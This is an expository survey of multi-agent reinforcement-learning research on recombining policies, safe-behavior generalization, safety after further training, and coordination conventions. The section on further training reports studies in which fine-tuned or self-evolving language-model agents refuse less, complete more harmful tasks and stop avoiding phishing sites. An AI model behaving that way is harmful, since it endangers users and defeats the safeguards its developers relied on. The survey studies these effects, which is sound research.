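Zhao and Li measured both rules in SFWorld, a simulated 5×5 grid in which agents earn reward for being near valuable cells. An episode lasts 40 steps, and at each step an agent moves in one of four directions or stays put. When two agents head for the same cell, the simulator blocks one of them with probability κ and deducts 2 points from that agent's reward. A collision in SFWorld is therefore a blocked move, and the simulator does not measure damage or injury.

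In one task the two agents' best regions don't overlap, and the agents never collided. Independent composition earned about 38 points at every κ tested, compared with about 23 for synchronized composition, so forcing the whole team onto one stored policy lost about 15 points. In the other task both agents have the same best region. The table gives results for that task, including those for a learned composer and for policies retrained from scratch for the objective.

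| κ | Independent: return | Independent: collision rate | Synchronized: return | Learned composer: return | Retrained: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.77 | 0 | 31.52 | 38.44 | 37.56 |
| 0.25 | 29.96 | 0.125 | 31.36 | 31.52 | 30.56 |
| 0.5 | 21.04 | 0.225 | 31.27 | 30.94 | 31.08 |
| 0.75 | 13.67 | 0.318 | 31.15 | 30.71 | 30.67 |
| 1 | 7.07 | 0.369 | 31.24 | 31.18 | 30.33 |

Independent composition did best when agents could share a cell freely and fell behind once a quarter of conflicts led to a collision. At κ = 1 it earned less than a quarter as much as synchronized composition. It did even worse with larger teams. With five agents at κ = 1, it earned −37.00 with a collision rate of 0.601, while synchronized composition earned 47.29.

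Almost all of the fall in return in the table comes from the collision penalty. If the collision rate is per time step, which fits the returns in every row, 0.369 collisions per step over 40 steps reduce the return by 29.5 points. Adding those back gives about 36.6 points from the valuable cells, 6 percent less than at κ = 0. An owner who tracked only what the agents collected would barely notice a change, even though collisions rose from none to more than one every three steps.

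### A learned rule for recombining policies

Zhao and Li also built MA-USFA, a method meant to combine the flexibility of independent composition with the reliability of synchronized composition. Its lower layer predicts each agent's successor features and takes the teammates' reward weights as an input, so the prediction can change when their objectives do. Its upper layer, the composer, receives the state of the whole team and the values of the stored policies, and chooses which policy each agent follows. The composer starts as independent composition and learns corrections from the team's actual reward. Neither layer needs more training when the weights change later.

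In SFWorld, the composer came close to the better of the two fixed rules at every κ. Averaged over both tasks, it earned 34.70, compared with 28.35 for synchronized and 28.22 for independent composition. But it has no performance guarantee, and it sometimes fell below the best stored policy. At κ = 0.5, it earned 30.94 in the main experiment and 28.34 in a second experiment with the same library, whose best policy had a value of about 31.27.

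The paper gives collision rates only for independent composition. The best return without collisions was about 38.8 points, so the composer's return of 31.18 at κ = 1 could reflect anywhere from zero to almost four collisions per episode.

The larger test simulated 196 traffic signals on a Manhattan street grid of 28 by 7 intersections. The features were queue length, waiting time, pressure (a measure of congestion) and speed. In one version all the signals shared the same weights, and in the other each signal had its own, drawn at random from 0.5 to 1.5 times the default.

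| Weights | Rule | Return | Completed trips | Mean wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Synchronized | 1993 | 356 | 11.95 |
| Shared | Independent | 2009 | 368 | 10.35 |
| Shared | Learned composer | 2165 | 518 | 6.60 |
| Different | Synchronized | 1527 | 352 | 8.50 |
| Different | Independent | 1515 | 337 | 8.57 |
| Different | Learned composer | 1650 | 483 | 5.48 |

The composer let through about 40 percent more trips than either fixed rule. Independent composition didn't collapse as it had in SFWorld, although the signals affect one another, so its failure depends on how much the interactions hurt performance, not just on whether they exist. The paper compares the composer with retrained policies only in SFWorld, so the traffic test doesn't show how close the composer came to what retraining could achieve.

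None of the traffic measures counts crashes, near misses or pedestrians. Traffic moved faster under the composer, at about 7 meters per second instead of 6.3 to 6.5. The higher speed improves the return, but its effect on people crossing the road is unknown.

### Collisions that the stored values leave out

Zhao and Li use "safe" to refer only to return. In SFWorld, the stored values don't include collisions because the designers deliberately left the 2-point collision penalty out of the features, so ψ · w gives only the value of what the agents collect.

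This can make even synchronized composition fail. The experimenters added to the library a joint policy that sends both agents to the contested region. At κ = 0, this raised the return from 31.52 to 38.72. At κ = 1, the team chose the same policy because its stored value was still the highest, but earned 7.08 even though the library contained policies worth 31.24. The teammates behaved exactly as they had when the values were measured, so outdated assumptions about them can't explain this failure. The collapse of independent composition in SFWorld therefore has two possible causes, which the experiment doesn't fully separate.

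Theoretical guarantees are weak when the features omit a penalty. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) extended the single-agent guarantee to rewards that the features only partly capture. The possible loss then includes 2/(1 − γ) times the largest reward the features miss at any step. With γ at 0.95 and a missing penalty of 2 points, that term is 80 points, about twice the highest return any two-agent team earned in SFWorld.

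Adding collisions to the features helps, but it still puts a price on them. Suppose each collision costs c points and the best stored policy never collides. The guarantee then says only that the recombined policy's reward, minus c times its expected collisions, is at least as high as the stored policy's reward. Rearranging gives

expected collisions ≤ (extra reward) / c.

If c is 1,000 and recombination adds 50 points from deliveries, the guarantee allows 0.05 collisions per run, or one every 20 runs, even when the policies in the library have none.

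To enforce a limit directly, the robot needs separate predictions for reward and harm. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, did this for single agents and confirmed that ordinary generalized policy improvement doesn't guarantee that a safety constraint will hold on the new task. Their method stores successor features for both quantities and combines them with a multiplier λ, like the one in constrained training. It estimates λ for each new task from the stored policies. In a grid of four rooms with traps, this led to fewer failures than ignoring the traps or giving them a fixed weight of 1, but some failures remained. The method also assumes that some mixture of the stored policies meets the limit on the new task. If each agent in a team chose separately, the predictions of both reward and harm would become outdated.

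### Switching between two collision-free policies

Switching policies can still make a fleet crash, even if the company avoids these problems by keeping only joint policies that have never caused a collision and always switching the whole team at once.

In the earlier crossing example, each robot moves one cell per step, and a robot that brakes rolls one more cell before it stops. Under the policy "A first", A drives straight through while B waits in the cell next to the crossing. The policy "B first" reverses the roles. Neither policy causes a collision if the team follows it from the start.

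Now the team switches from "A first" to "B first" when A is in the cell next to the crossing and still moving. A brakes but rolls one more cell, into the crossing. B, which now has priority, enters it in the same step, and they collide. If the team had followed "B first" all along, A would have started braking one cell earlier, so no test of that policy would have included this situation. For the same reason, the stored values for "B first" may be badly wrong here, even if collisions are among the features.

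The new policy must be able to avoid a collision from the exact state the team is in when it takes over. This problem is well known in switched systems, which change between modes of operation. Duke University's *Safety for Switched Systems* explains that when a system's dynamics change, so do the regions in which it can operate safely forever, so designers have to make those regions compatible with one another.

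A company could do this by letting a switch take effect only when every robot has stopped clear of the crossings, and by testing each policy from such positions. Each switch would then delay deliveries slightly, and the robots could no longer switch at an arbitrary step, as synchronized composition otherwise allows. The company would also have to ensure that every robot had received the order to switch before any of them moved. If B switches to "B first" while A is still following "A first", both robots have priority, which is the same failure that occurs under independent composition.

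## Why safe behavior can generalize worse than task skill

Stored policies help only if some were trained for an objective close to the new one. A single policy that takes the task as an input, like the driving network trained in Gigaflow, may also be given tasks it wasn't trained on. A robot trained this way may reach new destinations reliably but drive less safely on the way than it did to the destinations it was trained on. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor et al., 2026) argues that better training may not fix this, because the safe action can depend on the task in a more complicated way than an action that only completes the task.

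One experiment compares two students that learn by imitation, each copying a different teacher's actions. The first teacher only tries to complete the task, while the second also guards against danger. If both students do well on the training tasks but the second does much worse on new ones, safe behavior was learnable but hard to carry over.

### How sharply the right action changes

Suppose a robot comes through a doorway and has to choose a heading, and its task is defined by the direction of its destination. With nothing in the way, it heads straight there, so moving the destination by 2 degrees changes the right heading by 2 degrees. If a pillar in front of the doorway blocks every heading less than 20 degrees from straight ahead, the robot should head 20 degrees left for a destination 1 degree to the left, and 20 degrees right for a destination 1 degree to the right. The same 2-degree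 change in the task now changes the safe heading by 40 degrees.

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs:

Lip(f) = sup |f(a) − f(b)| / |a − b|.

Without the pillar, the constant is 1. With it, the pair above already gives 20, and closer pairs give higher ratios without limit.

Suppose two robots have each practiced only with destinations 5 degrees to either side, and for destinations in between, they interpolate linearly between the two headings they learned. For a new destination 1 degree to the right, the robot with no pillar in its way picks 1 degree right, which is correct. The robot with a pillar in its way picks 4 degrees right and hits it. Both performed perfectly in training, and more practice on the same two destinations wouldn't help. The second robot has misjudged where the safe route changes sides but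 hasn't learned a wrong goal, so this isn't goal misgeneralization.

Neural networks don't fill the gaps between examples with straight lines, but learning theory generally links a higher Lipschitz constant to a need for more examples. Slutzky and colleagues rely on that link but don't prove it for their own student networks. The constant describes only the steepest part of a function, so a robot that fails for destinations near the middle may be fine for all the others.

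### A case with exact answers

To compare the two kinds of teacher mathematically, Slutzky and colleagues use linear-quadratic control, a standard model in which the state changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Dwₜ.

Here x lists how far the system is from where it should be, u is the action, w is a disturbance such as wind, and A, B and D are fixed matrices. The reward at each step is

−xᵀQx − uᵀRu.

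The matrix Q sets how much each deviation matters, and R sets the penalty on effort. Q defines the task, so a new task changes the reward weights but not the environment, much like the smallest kind of retargeting.

The ordinary controller multiplies the state by a matrix K(Q), chosen to maximize expected reward when disturbances are random and average to zero. The robust controller has the same form but maximizes reward under the worst disturbances of limited total size, a criterion engineers call H∞-robustness. In this model, which has no obstacles, "safe" therefore means performing well under bad disturbances.

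In one dimension, both controllers have exact solutions. Let x be a drone's drift from its line, and suppose a quarter of the drift remains after each step if the drone does nothing (A = 0.25, with B, D and R equal to 1). At each step, the controller corrects a fixed fraction of the drift, called the gain. When the weight on drift rises from 0.06 to 0.15, the ordinary gain rises from 0.015 to 0.034, while the robust gain rises from 0.08 to 0.20. Over all weights, the robust controller's Lipschitz constant is 1.33, about five times the ordinary controller's 0.27.

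Above a weight of about 0.19, however, the robust gain stays at 0.25 while the ordinary gain keeps rising. The robust controller is harder to copy at low weights and easier at high ones, so an owner's experience would depend on the objectives they encountered.

Theorem 1 of the paper covers systems with more dimensions:

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] · Lip(K_ordinary).

The norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch any state, and ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are defined the same way for B and R⁻¹. The alignment factor α lies between 0 and 1. It is high if actions have the most effect and are penalized least in the direction where deviations last longest.

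The theorem requires deviations to die out fast enough on their own. It also requires A, B, D and R to be symmetric and have the same eigenvectors, so that the dynamics split into separate one-dimensional problems. Disturbances must also reach the direction that determines α, and deviations in that direction must not vanish in a single step.

The coefficient in front of Lip(K_ordinary) grows without limit as ‖A‖ shrinks. In one dimension, this happens because a system that corrects itself needs little control, so the ordinary controller's gain barely depends on the task. The robust controller doesn't become more sensitive to the task. The coefficient can also be below one, in which case the theorem doesn't show that the robust controller is harder to learn. For the drone above, the coefficient is 0.67, although the true ratio is 5.

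Slutzky and colleagues therefore estimated the ratio in simulation. In random four-dimensional systems, the ratio was consistently above one, both where the coefficient was below one and in 90 systems drawn without regard to the theorem's assumptions. Each estimate compared controllers for up to 4,800 tasks.

They then trained networks to predict the controller from Q in ten dimensions, using 64,000 tasks for training and 16,000 for testing. They measured error as the squared difference from the teacher's output, divided by the squared size of that output and multiplied by 10,000. On unseen tasks, the error was 1,265.53 for the robust controller and 14.16 for the ordinary one, or about 12.7 and 0.14 percent. On the training tasks, the robust student did better, with an error of 1.21 against 13.21. In a second test, the students trained on 800 tasks, with examples of single actions instead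 of whole controllers. Their errors on unseen tasks rose to 4,018.10 for the robust controller and 33.76 for the ordinary one.

### A drone and an office agent

In the next experiment, which has nonlinear dynamics, a network steers a simulated 27-gram quadcopter from a fixed starting area to a target position. The ordinary teacher's only objective is to reach the target. The risk-avoiding teacher also stays out of 25 forbidden cubes. The risk-handling teacher was trained against an adversary that pushes the quadcopter with a force of up to 20 percent of its weight. Each student learned from flights to 30 targets and was then tested on 10 new ones.

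In the other experiment, a small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, learned to create and update records in customer-management software. Its teacher was GPT-5.2, either with or without seven safety rules in its instructions. The rules required, for example, warning the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number that doesn't have ten digits. The student trained on 24 kinds of task and was tested on 6 new ones.

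The drone errors use the same scale as before. The office errors are the percentage of actions that didn't exactly match the teacher's.

| Student | Teacher | Error on trained tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Ordinary | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Drone | Avoids forbidden cubes | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Drone | Withstands pushes | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Office agent | Ordinary | 15.77 | 16.93 |
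| Office agent | Follows safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |

All three drone students copied their teachers almost perfectly on new flights to trained targets. On unseen targets, the two safe students had six to eight times the error of the ordinary one. As a share of the action's size, the typical difference from the teacher was about 12 and 14 percent for the safe students and 5 percent for the ordinary one. For the office agent, moving to new tasks added 1.2 percentage points to the ordinary student's error and 9.5 to the safe student's.

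These numbers measure how closely each student imitates its teacher, not how often it causes accidents. A drone that passes a cube at twice the teacher's distance has a large imitation error but has done nothing dangerous, while a tiny error next to a cube can put it inside the cube. The drone test also scores each action along the teacher's flight path, so it doesn't measure what happens when a student's mistakes take it somewhere the teacher never went. For the office agent, a correct warning in different words counts as an error, which may penalize the safe student more because its teacher sends more messages. That student also had to infer the rules from examples, whereas an owner could put them in its instructions.

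Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured safety outcomes directly in policies that learned from reward instead of from a teacher. They used eight algorithms with cost limits to train simulated advisers that recommend insulin doses and meals to people with diabetes. Policies that met their limits on the training patients often broke them on patients with different metabolisms. The study changed the environment, not the objective, but it confirms that a policy can meet a limit in training and break it elsewhere, even when harm is measured directly.

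### From one agent to a team

None of these experiments involves more than one agent. If a central controller chooses every robot's action, the team is mathematically one large agent, so Theorem 1 applies if the team meets its assumptions. But a linear model can't represent two robots colliding, so it leaves out the main danger in shared aisles.

A crossing is similar to the pillar example. Suppose robots A and B meet there, and the one with the more valuable load goes first. If a small change in the reward weights makes B's linen worth more than A's blood samples, the order reverses and both robots must change their actions. Robots that ignore collisions would both keep driving whatever the weights, so the safe joint action changes abruptly at a point where theirs stays the same.

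Robots that decide separately also have to agree on where the jump is. Say B should take priority once the weight on linen exceeds 0.50. If A's network switches at 0.52 and B's at 0.48, both robots take priority at any weight in between and collide. If the errors are reversed, both wait. Each network's switch point is off by only 0.02, which would barely affect an error averaged over all weights. Slutzky and colleagues did not test anything like this, so it remains a prediction.

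The company can also avoid the problem by using a fixed rule. If the robot on the right always goes first, priority no longer depends on the reward weights, and the Lipschitz constant of that choice is zero. Some urgent deliveries will then wait behind linen deliveries. A fixed minimum distance from people works in the same way. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for descriptions of tasks and dangers that simplify the relationship between them. Their argument therefore gives reason to doubt safe behavior that a policy has to work out for each new task, but much less reason to doubt a rule that is the same for every task.

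### Safe behavior after further training

An owner may instead take a finished agent and train it on the new work. Its safe behavior may then fade, as with any retrained policy. This mechanism differs from the one Slutzky and colleagues describe, but the owner would see much the same result. Most of the evidence comes from language models, and most of it defines safety as refusing harmful requests, which is very different from avoiding collisions. But the procedure in these studies resembles the owner's, since they take a system that behaved acceptably, train it on harmless examples of a new job, and test it again.

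In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on harmless demonstrations of web navigation and coding. After web training, Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate rose from 2.4 to 22.4 percent on ordinary web tasks and from 23.8 to 61.9 percent on harmful ones. Its refusal rate on the harmful tasks fell from 31.8 to 7.9 percent.

Some of that increase probably comes from greater skill, since an agent that can hardly use a website can't do much damage on one. This is clearer in the other two models in the web test, which both refused slightly more often after training, although one completed twice as many harmful tasks as before and the other four times as many. In coding, by contrast, refusals fell in all five models tested, from 19.9 to 3.2 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash but only from 40.1 to 37.0 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The web result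 may be more relevant to a robot owner, because a system can become more dangerous by becoming more capable, without losing whatever restraint it had.

The pattern appears in chat models as well as agents, and across different kinds of task. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training chat models on school mathematics weakened their refusals, though less than training on harmful data did. In *SafeSearch* (2025), search agents trained only to answer questions correctly gave the best answers but also produced substantially more harmful output.

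Agents that improve themselves can also become less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a computer-use agent before and after it trained on tasks it had created, and found that it had become less safe in most categories of risk. For example, it no longer avoided phishing websites. When they let a coding agent keep notes on strategies that had worked, its refusals of harmful requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, although its weights never changed. A certificate that identified a system by its weights would still have covered that agent. In *SEABench* (2026), agents in all but one combination of model and method completed more tasks after adapting themselves, but safety failures also rose significantly overall.

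Other studies found that safe behavior lasted. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training chat models for mathematics and code. Supervised fine-tuning, which copies example answers, raised the share of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards only answers that a program can check, lowered it by about 3 points. The supervised models came from other groups with their own training data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. One reward-trained model also became less safe, going from 9.9 to 15.7 percent harmful answers on the largest set of harmful prompts.

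Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of when safety should last. Their training method penalizes a model for moving away from its starting behavior, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each way of answering by exp(g/β), where g is the chance that answering that way succeeds, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If safe and unsafe ways of answering succeed equally often, the share of safe answers doesn't change.

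That condition is plausible for a mathematics problem, where being rude or dangerous doesn't help. It fails for a delivery robot, because cutting a corner is both riskier and faster. Suppose that before training, a robot drives carefully in half its runs and carelessly in the rest, and delivers on time in 80 percent of careful runs and 90 percent of careless ones. With β at 0.1, the ideal result of training is a robot that drives carefully in only 27 percent of its runs.

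*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports the result closest to a change of objective. The agents use simulated tools on 144 tasks, most of them legitimate requests that can go wrong. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug without specifying the new dose. Before safety training, one of the models looked up the old dose and guessed a new one, but after training it asked the user what the new dose should be.

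Plaut trained four models for safety and then trained them again, on the same tasks, purely for helpfulness. The share of the safety gain that lasted is

(S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help),

where S_safe is the safety score after safety training alone, S_help the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_both the score after one followed by the other. It averaged 84 percent on tasks kept out of training, and for individual models it ranged from 64 percent to slightly over 100. In the reverse order, almost none of the helpfulness gain survived later safety training.

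Plaut had expected the opposite, and can't explain why safety lasted or rule out that the helpfulness training was weak. The study covers one benchmark and one training method, which adjusted only small add-on matrices instead of the full network. The models had also scored poorly on safety to begin with, so the safe behavior that lasted came from Plaut's own recent training on the same kind of task, not from the developers' original safeguards.

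Ordinary safety tests can also miss a loss of safety. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* that a model trained to search scored 92.5 percent on refusals, about the same as the original model's 91.8 percent. But a stress test showed that the trained model had become much less safe.

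## Coordination conventions when the reward changes

Most studies of further training follow one agent at a time. But a robot in a fleet can keep everything it learned and still become dangerous if its partners drop a shared habit that helped keep it safe. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) gives the example of driving on the right, which lets drivers avoid each other without knowing where the others are going.

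### Two robots at a doorway

Robots A and B approach a doorway from opposite sides. If both keep to their own right, or both to their own left, they pass and earn 1 point each. If they choose differently, they collide and lose 10 points each. The company then adds a bonus of x points whenever A goes left, perhaps because a scanner on that side logs its cargo. In the table, A's points come first.

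| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps right | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| A keeps left | x − 10, −10 | 1 + x, 1 |

If B always keeps right, A earns 1 point on the right and x − 10 on the left, so A changes sides only if the bonus x is greater than 11, which is enough to outweigh a collision at every meeting. The convention appears stable for smaller bonuses. A bonus of 2 points, for example, doesn't change A's choice.

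That calculation assumes that A trains against the B it will meet. Suppose the engineers instead train new policies for both robots in simulation, starting from blank networks. At first both robots choose sides at random. Keeping right then earns A −4.5 points on average and keeping left earns −4.5 + x, so any positive bonus pushes A to the left. Once A goes left more than half the time, B does better there too, and the pair will probably settle on the left, after which they never collide in the simulator.

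The company then installs the new policy in A only. A goes left, B still follows the old policy and keeps right, and they collide every time they meet. With a bonus of 2, A loses 8 points each time, whereas it would have earned 1 by keeping right.

Starting from the old networks would usually prevent this. If both robots begin by keeping right 95 percent of the time, A earns 0.45 points on the right and x − 9.45 on the left, where x is the bonus, so the bonus has to exceed 9.9 before A starts to drift left. The size of the reward change matters less than where training starts and who the training partners are. Even with no bonus, two untrained networks have an even chance of settling on the left, so rebuilding the same product from scratch can also break a convention.

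Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, studied how the reward affects which of several stable outcomes a pair of agents learns. In one of their games, two hunters earn 4 points each if both go for a stag and 1 each if both go for a hare. If only one goes for the stag, that hunter loses 10 points and the other earns 3. Both matching choices are stable, but a theorem in the paper implies that standard training from a random start leads both hunters to choose the stag at most 16 percent of the time. If the lone stag hunter loses 100 points instead of 10, the limit falls to about 2 percent, even though the rewards for matching choices are unchanged.

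Tang and colleagues also found that behavior a team learns under one reward can persist after the reward changes. In a grid game, two agents could catch a monster together for 5 points each or eat apples for 2, and an agent that met the monster alone lost 2. Ordinary training on this reward never led to joint hunting. When pairs were first trained on other weights, such as apples worth nothing, some learned to hunt together and kept doing so after further training on the original reward. The details could still change. One pair had learned to wait for the monster on a particular cell, but after the further training the agents met up first and then went after it together. A fleet owner would care about this kind of detail, because two robots can't coordinate if they go to different meeting places.

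### Separating rules from conventions

A robot going through a doorway has to avoid the doorpost no matter who is coming the other way. Shih and colleagues call this behavior rule-dependent. They call the choice of which side to pass on convention-dependent, because the robot and its partner could have settled on either side. They then ask when a partner's conventions should carry over if only the reward changes.

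Their answer uses the value of each action the partner could take, on the assumption that the other agent responds as well as possible:

Q_s(a_p) = max Q(s, a_e, a_p), taken over a_e.

Shih and colleagues model a convention as a function ρ that chooses the partner's action, a_p = ρ(s, Q_s). Here s is the state, and Q_s contains the values in that state of the partner's action a_p and the other agent's response a_e. The partner takes the same action under the old and new rewards if Q_s is the same, but may act differently if Q_s changes.

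This condition is very strict. The values include later rewards, so a new bonus at the packing station can change them at every doorway on the way there. Doubling all rewards doubles every value and breaks the condition, even though the ranking of choices stays the same. The model also treats each state separately, so a partner keeping right at one doorway gives no information about what it will do at the next. Real networks probably carry habits from one doorway to another, which may help or hurt coordination.

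Shih and colleagues built the distinction into a policy with two parts. A task module takes the state and outputs a probability for each action, along with some intermediate numbers. A separate module for each partner turns those numbers into a second set of probabilities. The policy multiplies the two sets and rescales the result to add up to one. During training, a penalty pushes the task module toward the average of the best responses to all partners.

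At a doorway where half the training partners keep right and half keep left, the task module might give a 49 percent probability to each side and 2 percent to hitting the doorpost. If the module for one partner gives 90 percent to the right and 5 percent each to the left and the doorpost, the combined policy keeps right about 95 percent of the time and hits the post about 0.2 percent of the time. The engineers train a new partner module for each new partner without changing the task module, and when the reward changes, they retrain only the task module.

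### How people carried a convention over

The approach relies on partners keeping their conventions, so Shih and colleagues checked whether people keep theirs. They put 23 pairs in separate rooms and had each person choose one of four options. A pair scored 1 point if both people chose the same good option and nothing otherwise. Partners saw each other's choice after each try but couldn't otherwise communicate. Each pair had five tries at three versions of the game and then moved on to three changed versions.

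In one version, options 2 and 4 were good both before and after the change. In another, options 3 and 4 were good before it and options 1 and 2 afterward. The paper lists every pair's choices, which give these totals for successful first tries:

| Good options after the change | First try before the change | First try after the change |
|---|---|---|
| The same two | 13 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| A different two | 9 of 23 | 11 of 23 |

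The pairs' shared history helped a lot when the good options stayed the same. Of the 22 pairs that had agreed on an option by their fifth try, 21 chose it again at once. When the good options changed, that history barely helped on the first try, although 22 of the 23 pairs had found a new agreement by the fifth. The pairs only missed a point when their choices didn't match, but at the doorway, 12 of the 23 would have collided before reaching a new agreement.

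Shih and colleagues conclude that people carry conventions over where the set of best options is similar, which is a looser condition than the equal values in their model. Their results don't establish which condition matters, because every option had a reward of 0 or 1, so when the best options stayed the same, their values did too. A fleet owner will more often face an intermediate case, where keeping right and keeping left are both still fine but one now has a slightly higher reward. The doorway game suggests that the outcome then depends on how the partners retrain, but Shih and colleagues have no data on this case.

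The tests with artificial partners leave the same gap, because Shih and colleagues programmed the partners to keep their conventions. In one test, agents chose among eight options in four situations, and the experimenters changed the reward only in situations with a single good option. In the other, two agents placed colored blocks to match a pattern that only one of them could see, and the experimenters reversed where the red block belonged. In both, the policy trained with the extra penalty worked better than a modular policy trained without it when paired with familiar partners on the changed task, with no practice on that combination. These results show that an agent can use a partner's stable habits, but they don't show whether a learned partner's habits are stable.

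### Training agents to avoid arbitrary choices

Another approach is to keep arbitrary conventions from forming. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced a method for this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* and explained it with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull a lever, and they score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and one is worth 0.9. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the nine, but separately trained pairs rarely settle on the same one, and picking among the nine at random scores about 0.11 points on average. The 0.9 lever is the better choice because it is the only one a stranger can also identify.

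Other-play finds such choices by relabeling the game during training. The designers first list its symmetries, which are ways of swapping labels that leave the dynamics and rewards unchanged, such as exchanging two levers that both pay 1. In each episode, the partner plays under a randomly chosen relabeling φ, and training maximizes the average return

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))].

A habit such as "pull the third lever" now usually fails because the partner's third lever is often a different one. Agents earn a high return only if their choices still match after the levers are relabeled.

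Hu and colleagues tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about color or number and try to play the cards in order, for up to 25 points. The rules treat all colors alike, so the researchers shuffled the colors between partners. They also trained agents on an extra task, predicting whether their own cards were playable.

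| Training | Score with own partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

These differences barely showed when the agents were tested with their own partners. Twenty members of a board game club then averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45 percent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 percent with an earlier self-play agent.

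Shuffling colors stops agents from giving "red" a private meaning, but it doesn't remove every arbitrary habit. One agent still used a hint of any color to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Robots could have the same problem. Other-play that treats left and right as interchangeable wouldn't settle whether a loaded robot or an empty one goes first, because the two differ in more than their labels.

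The plain doorway game shows a more basic limit of other-play. With no bonus, left and right are symmetric, so robots trained with other-play have no reason to prefer either side, and they collide half the time. If they could also stop and call for help, for a penalty of 1 point each, other-play would teach them to do that. This is safe but too slow for a building with many doorways.

### Coordinating with strangers in 2026

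*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limit. In its simplest test, two agents have to choose the same card out of five, none of which stands out. Each agent can see which part of the scene its partner's network is attending to, and learns to move its own attention there before choosing. This improved coordination between separately trained agents in the card game and in two more complex games. The equivalent for robots would be a turn signal, which works only if every manufacturer's robots can send and read it.

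Benintendi and colleagues also report that separately trained Hanabi agents now score best together when they are trained with a standard algorithm and an unusually large bonus for keeping their actions random. So a special method may not be necessary, at least in that game.

Agents trained by ordinary self-play still coordinate badly with unfamiliar partners in some larger teams. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a task in which four agents spread out to four destinations, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own partners and 77 with separately trained partners. The best of four earlier methods that vary the training partners scored 236 with separately trained partners, and the paper's new method scored 957.

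Kang and colleagues' new method changes the reward for some training partners by adding a penalty for coming near a particular state. Different penalties led to different ways of dividing up the work. The main agent kept the original reward and learned to work with all of these partners. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, it scored 168 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 38 when it trained without the penalized partners. In a study with 40 people, the method also had the fewest collisions per delivery of those tested, one of the few measurements in the field of anything like harm.

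A fleet owner might routinely add a small penalty for entering one area, for example to keep robots away from a loading bay. Kang and colleagues add such penalties on purpose because they reliably produce partners with new conventions, so the owner's change could also alter how the robots coordinate. Their result also suggests a remedy, which is to train robots with partners that have already learned under altered rewards.

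*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses random reward changes to create varied partners. Its agent works out which group a new partner resembles and switches to a policy trained for that group. Sriraman and colleagues assume that some partners know several conventions, so their agent experiments to find the best one the partner can follow. They also criticize other-play as unrealistic for working with people, who often settle on habits from their own past even when a more obvious choice exists.

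Methods that adapt to the partner need time to observe it. In a cooking game, a wrong guess costs a few seconds. Two robots that meet at a blind corner may have no earlier moves to learn from, and an agent that tests its partner's habits by trying one side could cause the collision it is meant to prevent. Sriraman and colleagues define compatible partners by their return alone, so their results don't show how often such tests would end badly. (Training across many environments is another way to make agents less dependent on particular partners.)

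### Other-play under a changed reward

A policy without arbitrary conventions might be steadier when the reward changes. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and there are arguments on both sides.

One argument for other-play is that it ties the choice of convention to the task instead of to chance, so two manufacturers that separately retrain their robots for the same new reward should arrive at the same convention. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) provides encouraging evidence that separately trained agents can coordinate when the reward stays the same. The researchers trained other-play agents for one cooperative game with 22 versions of the software, and kept the 11 whose agents played well with their own partners. Agents from the same version scored 4.89 together on average, and agents from different versions scored 4.85. The versions varied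 in settings including the discount factor, but all used the same reward function.

Coordination can fail when only one partner has the new reward. In the lever game, suppose the owner lowers one of the 1-point levers to 0.95. Two levers now have unique values, and other-play chooses the higher one. A retrained agent pulls the 0.95 lever while an old one still pulls the 0.9 lever, so they never match. If the owner instead raises the 0.9 lever to 1, all ten levers are worth the same, and even two retrained agents match only one time in ten.

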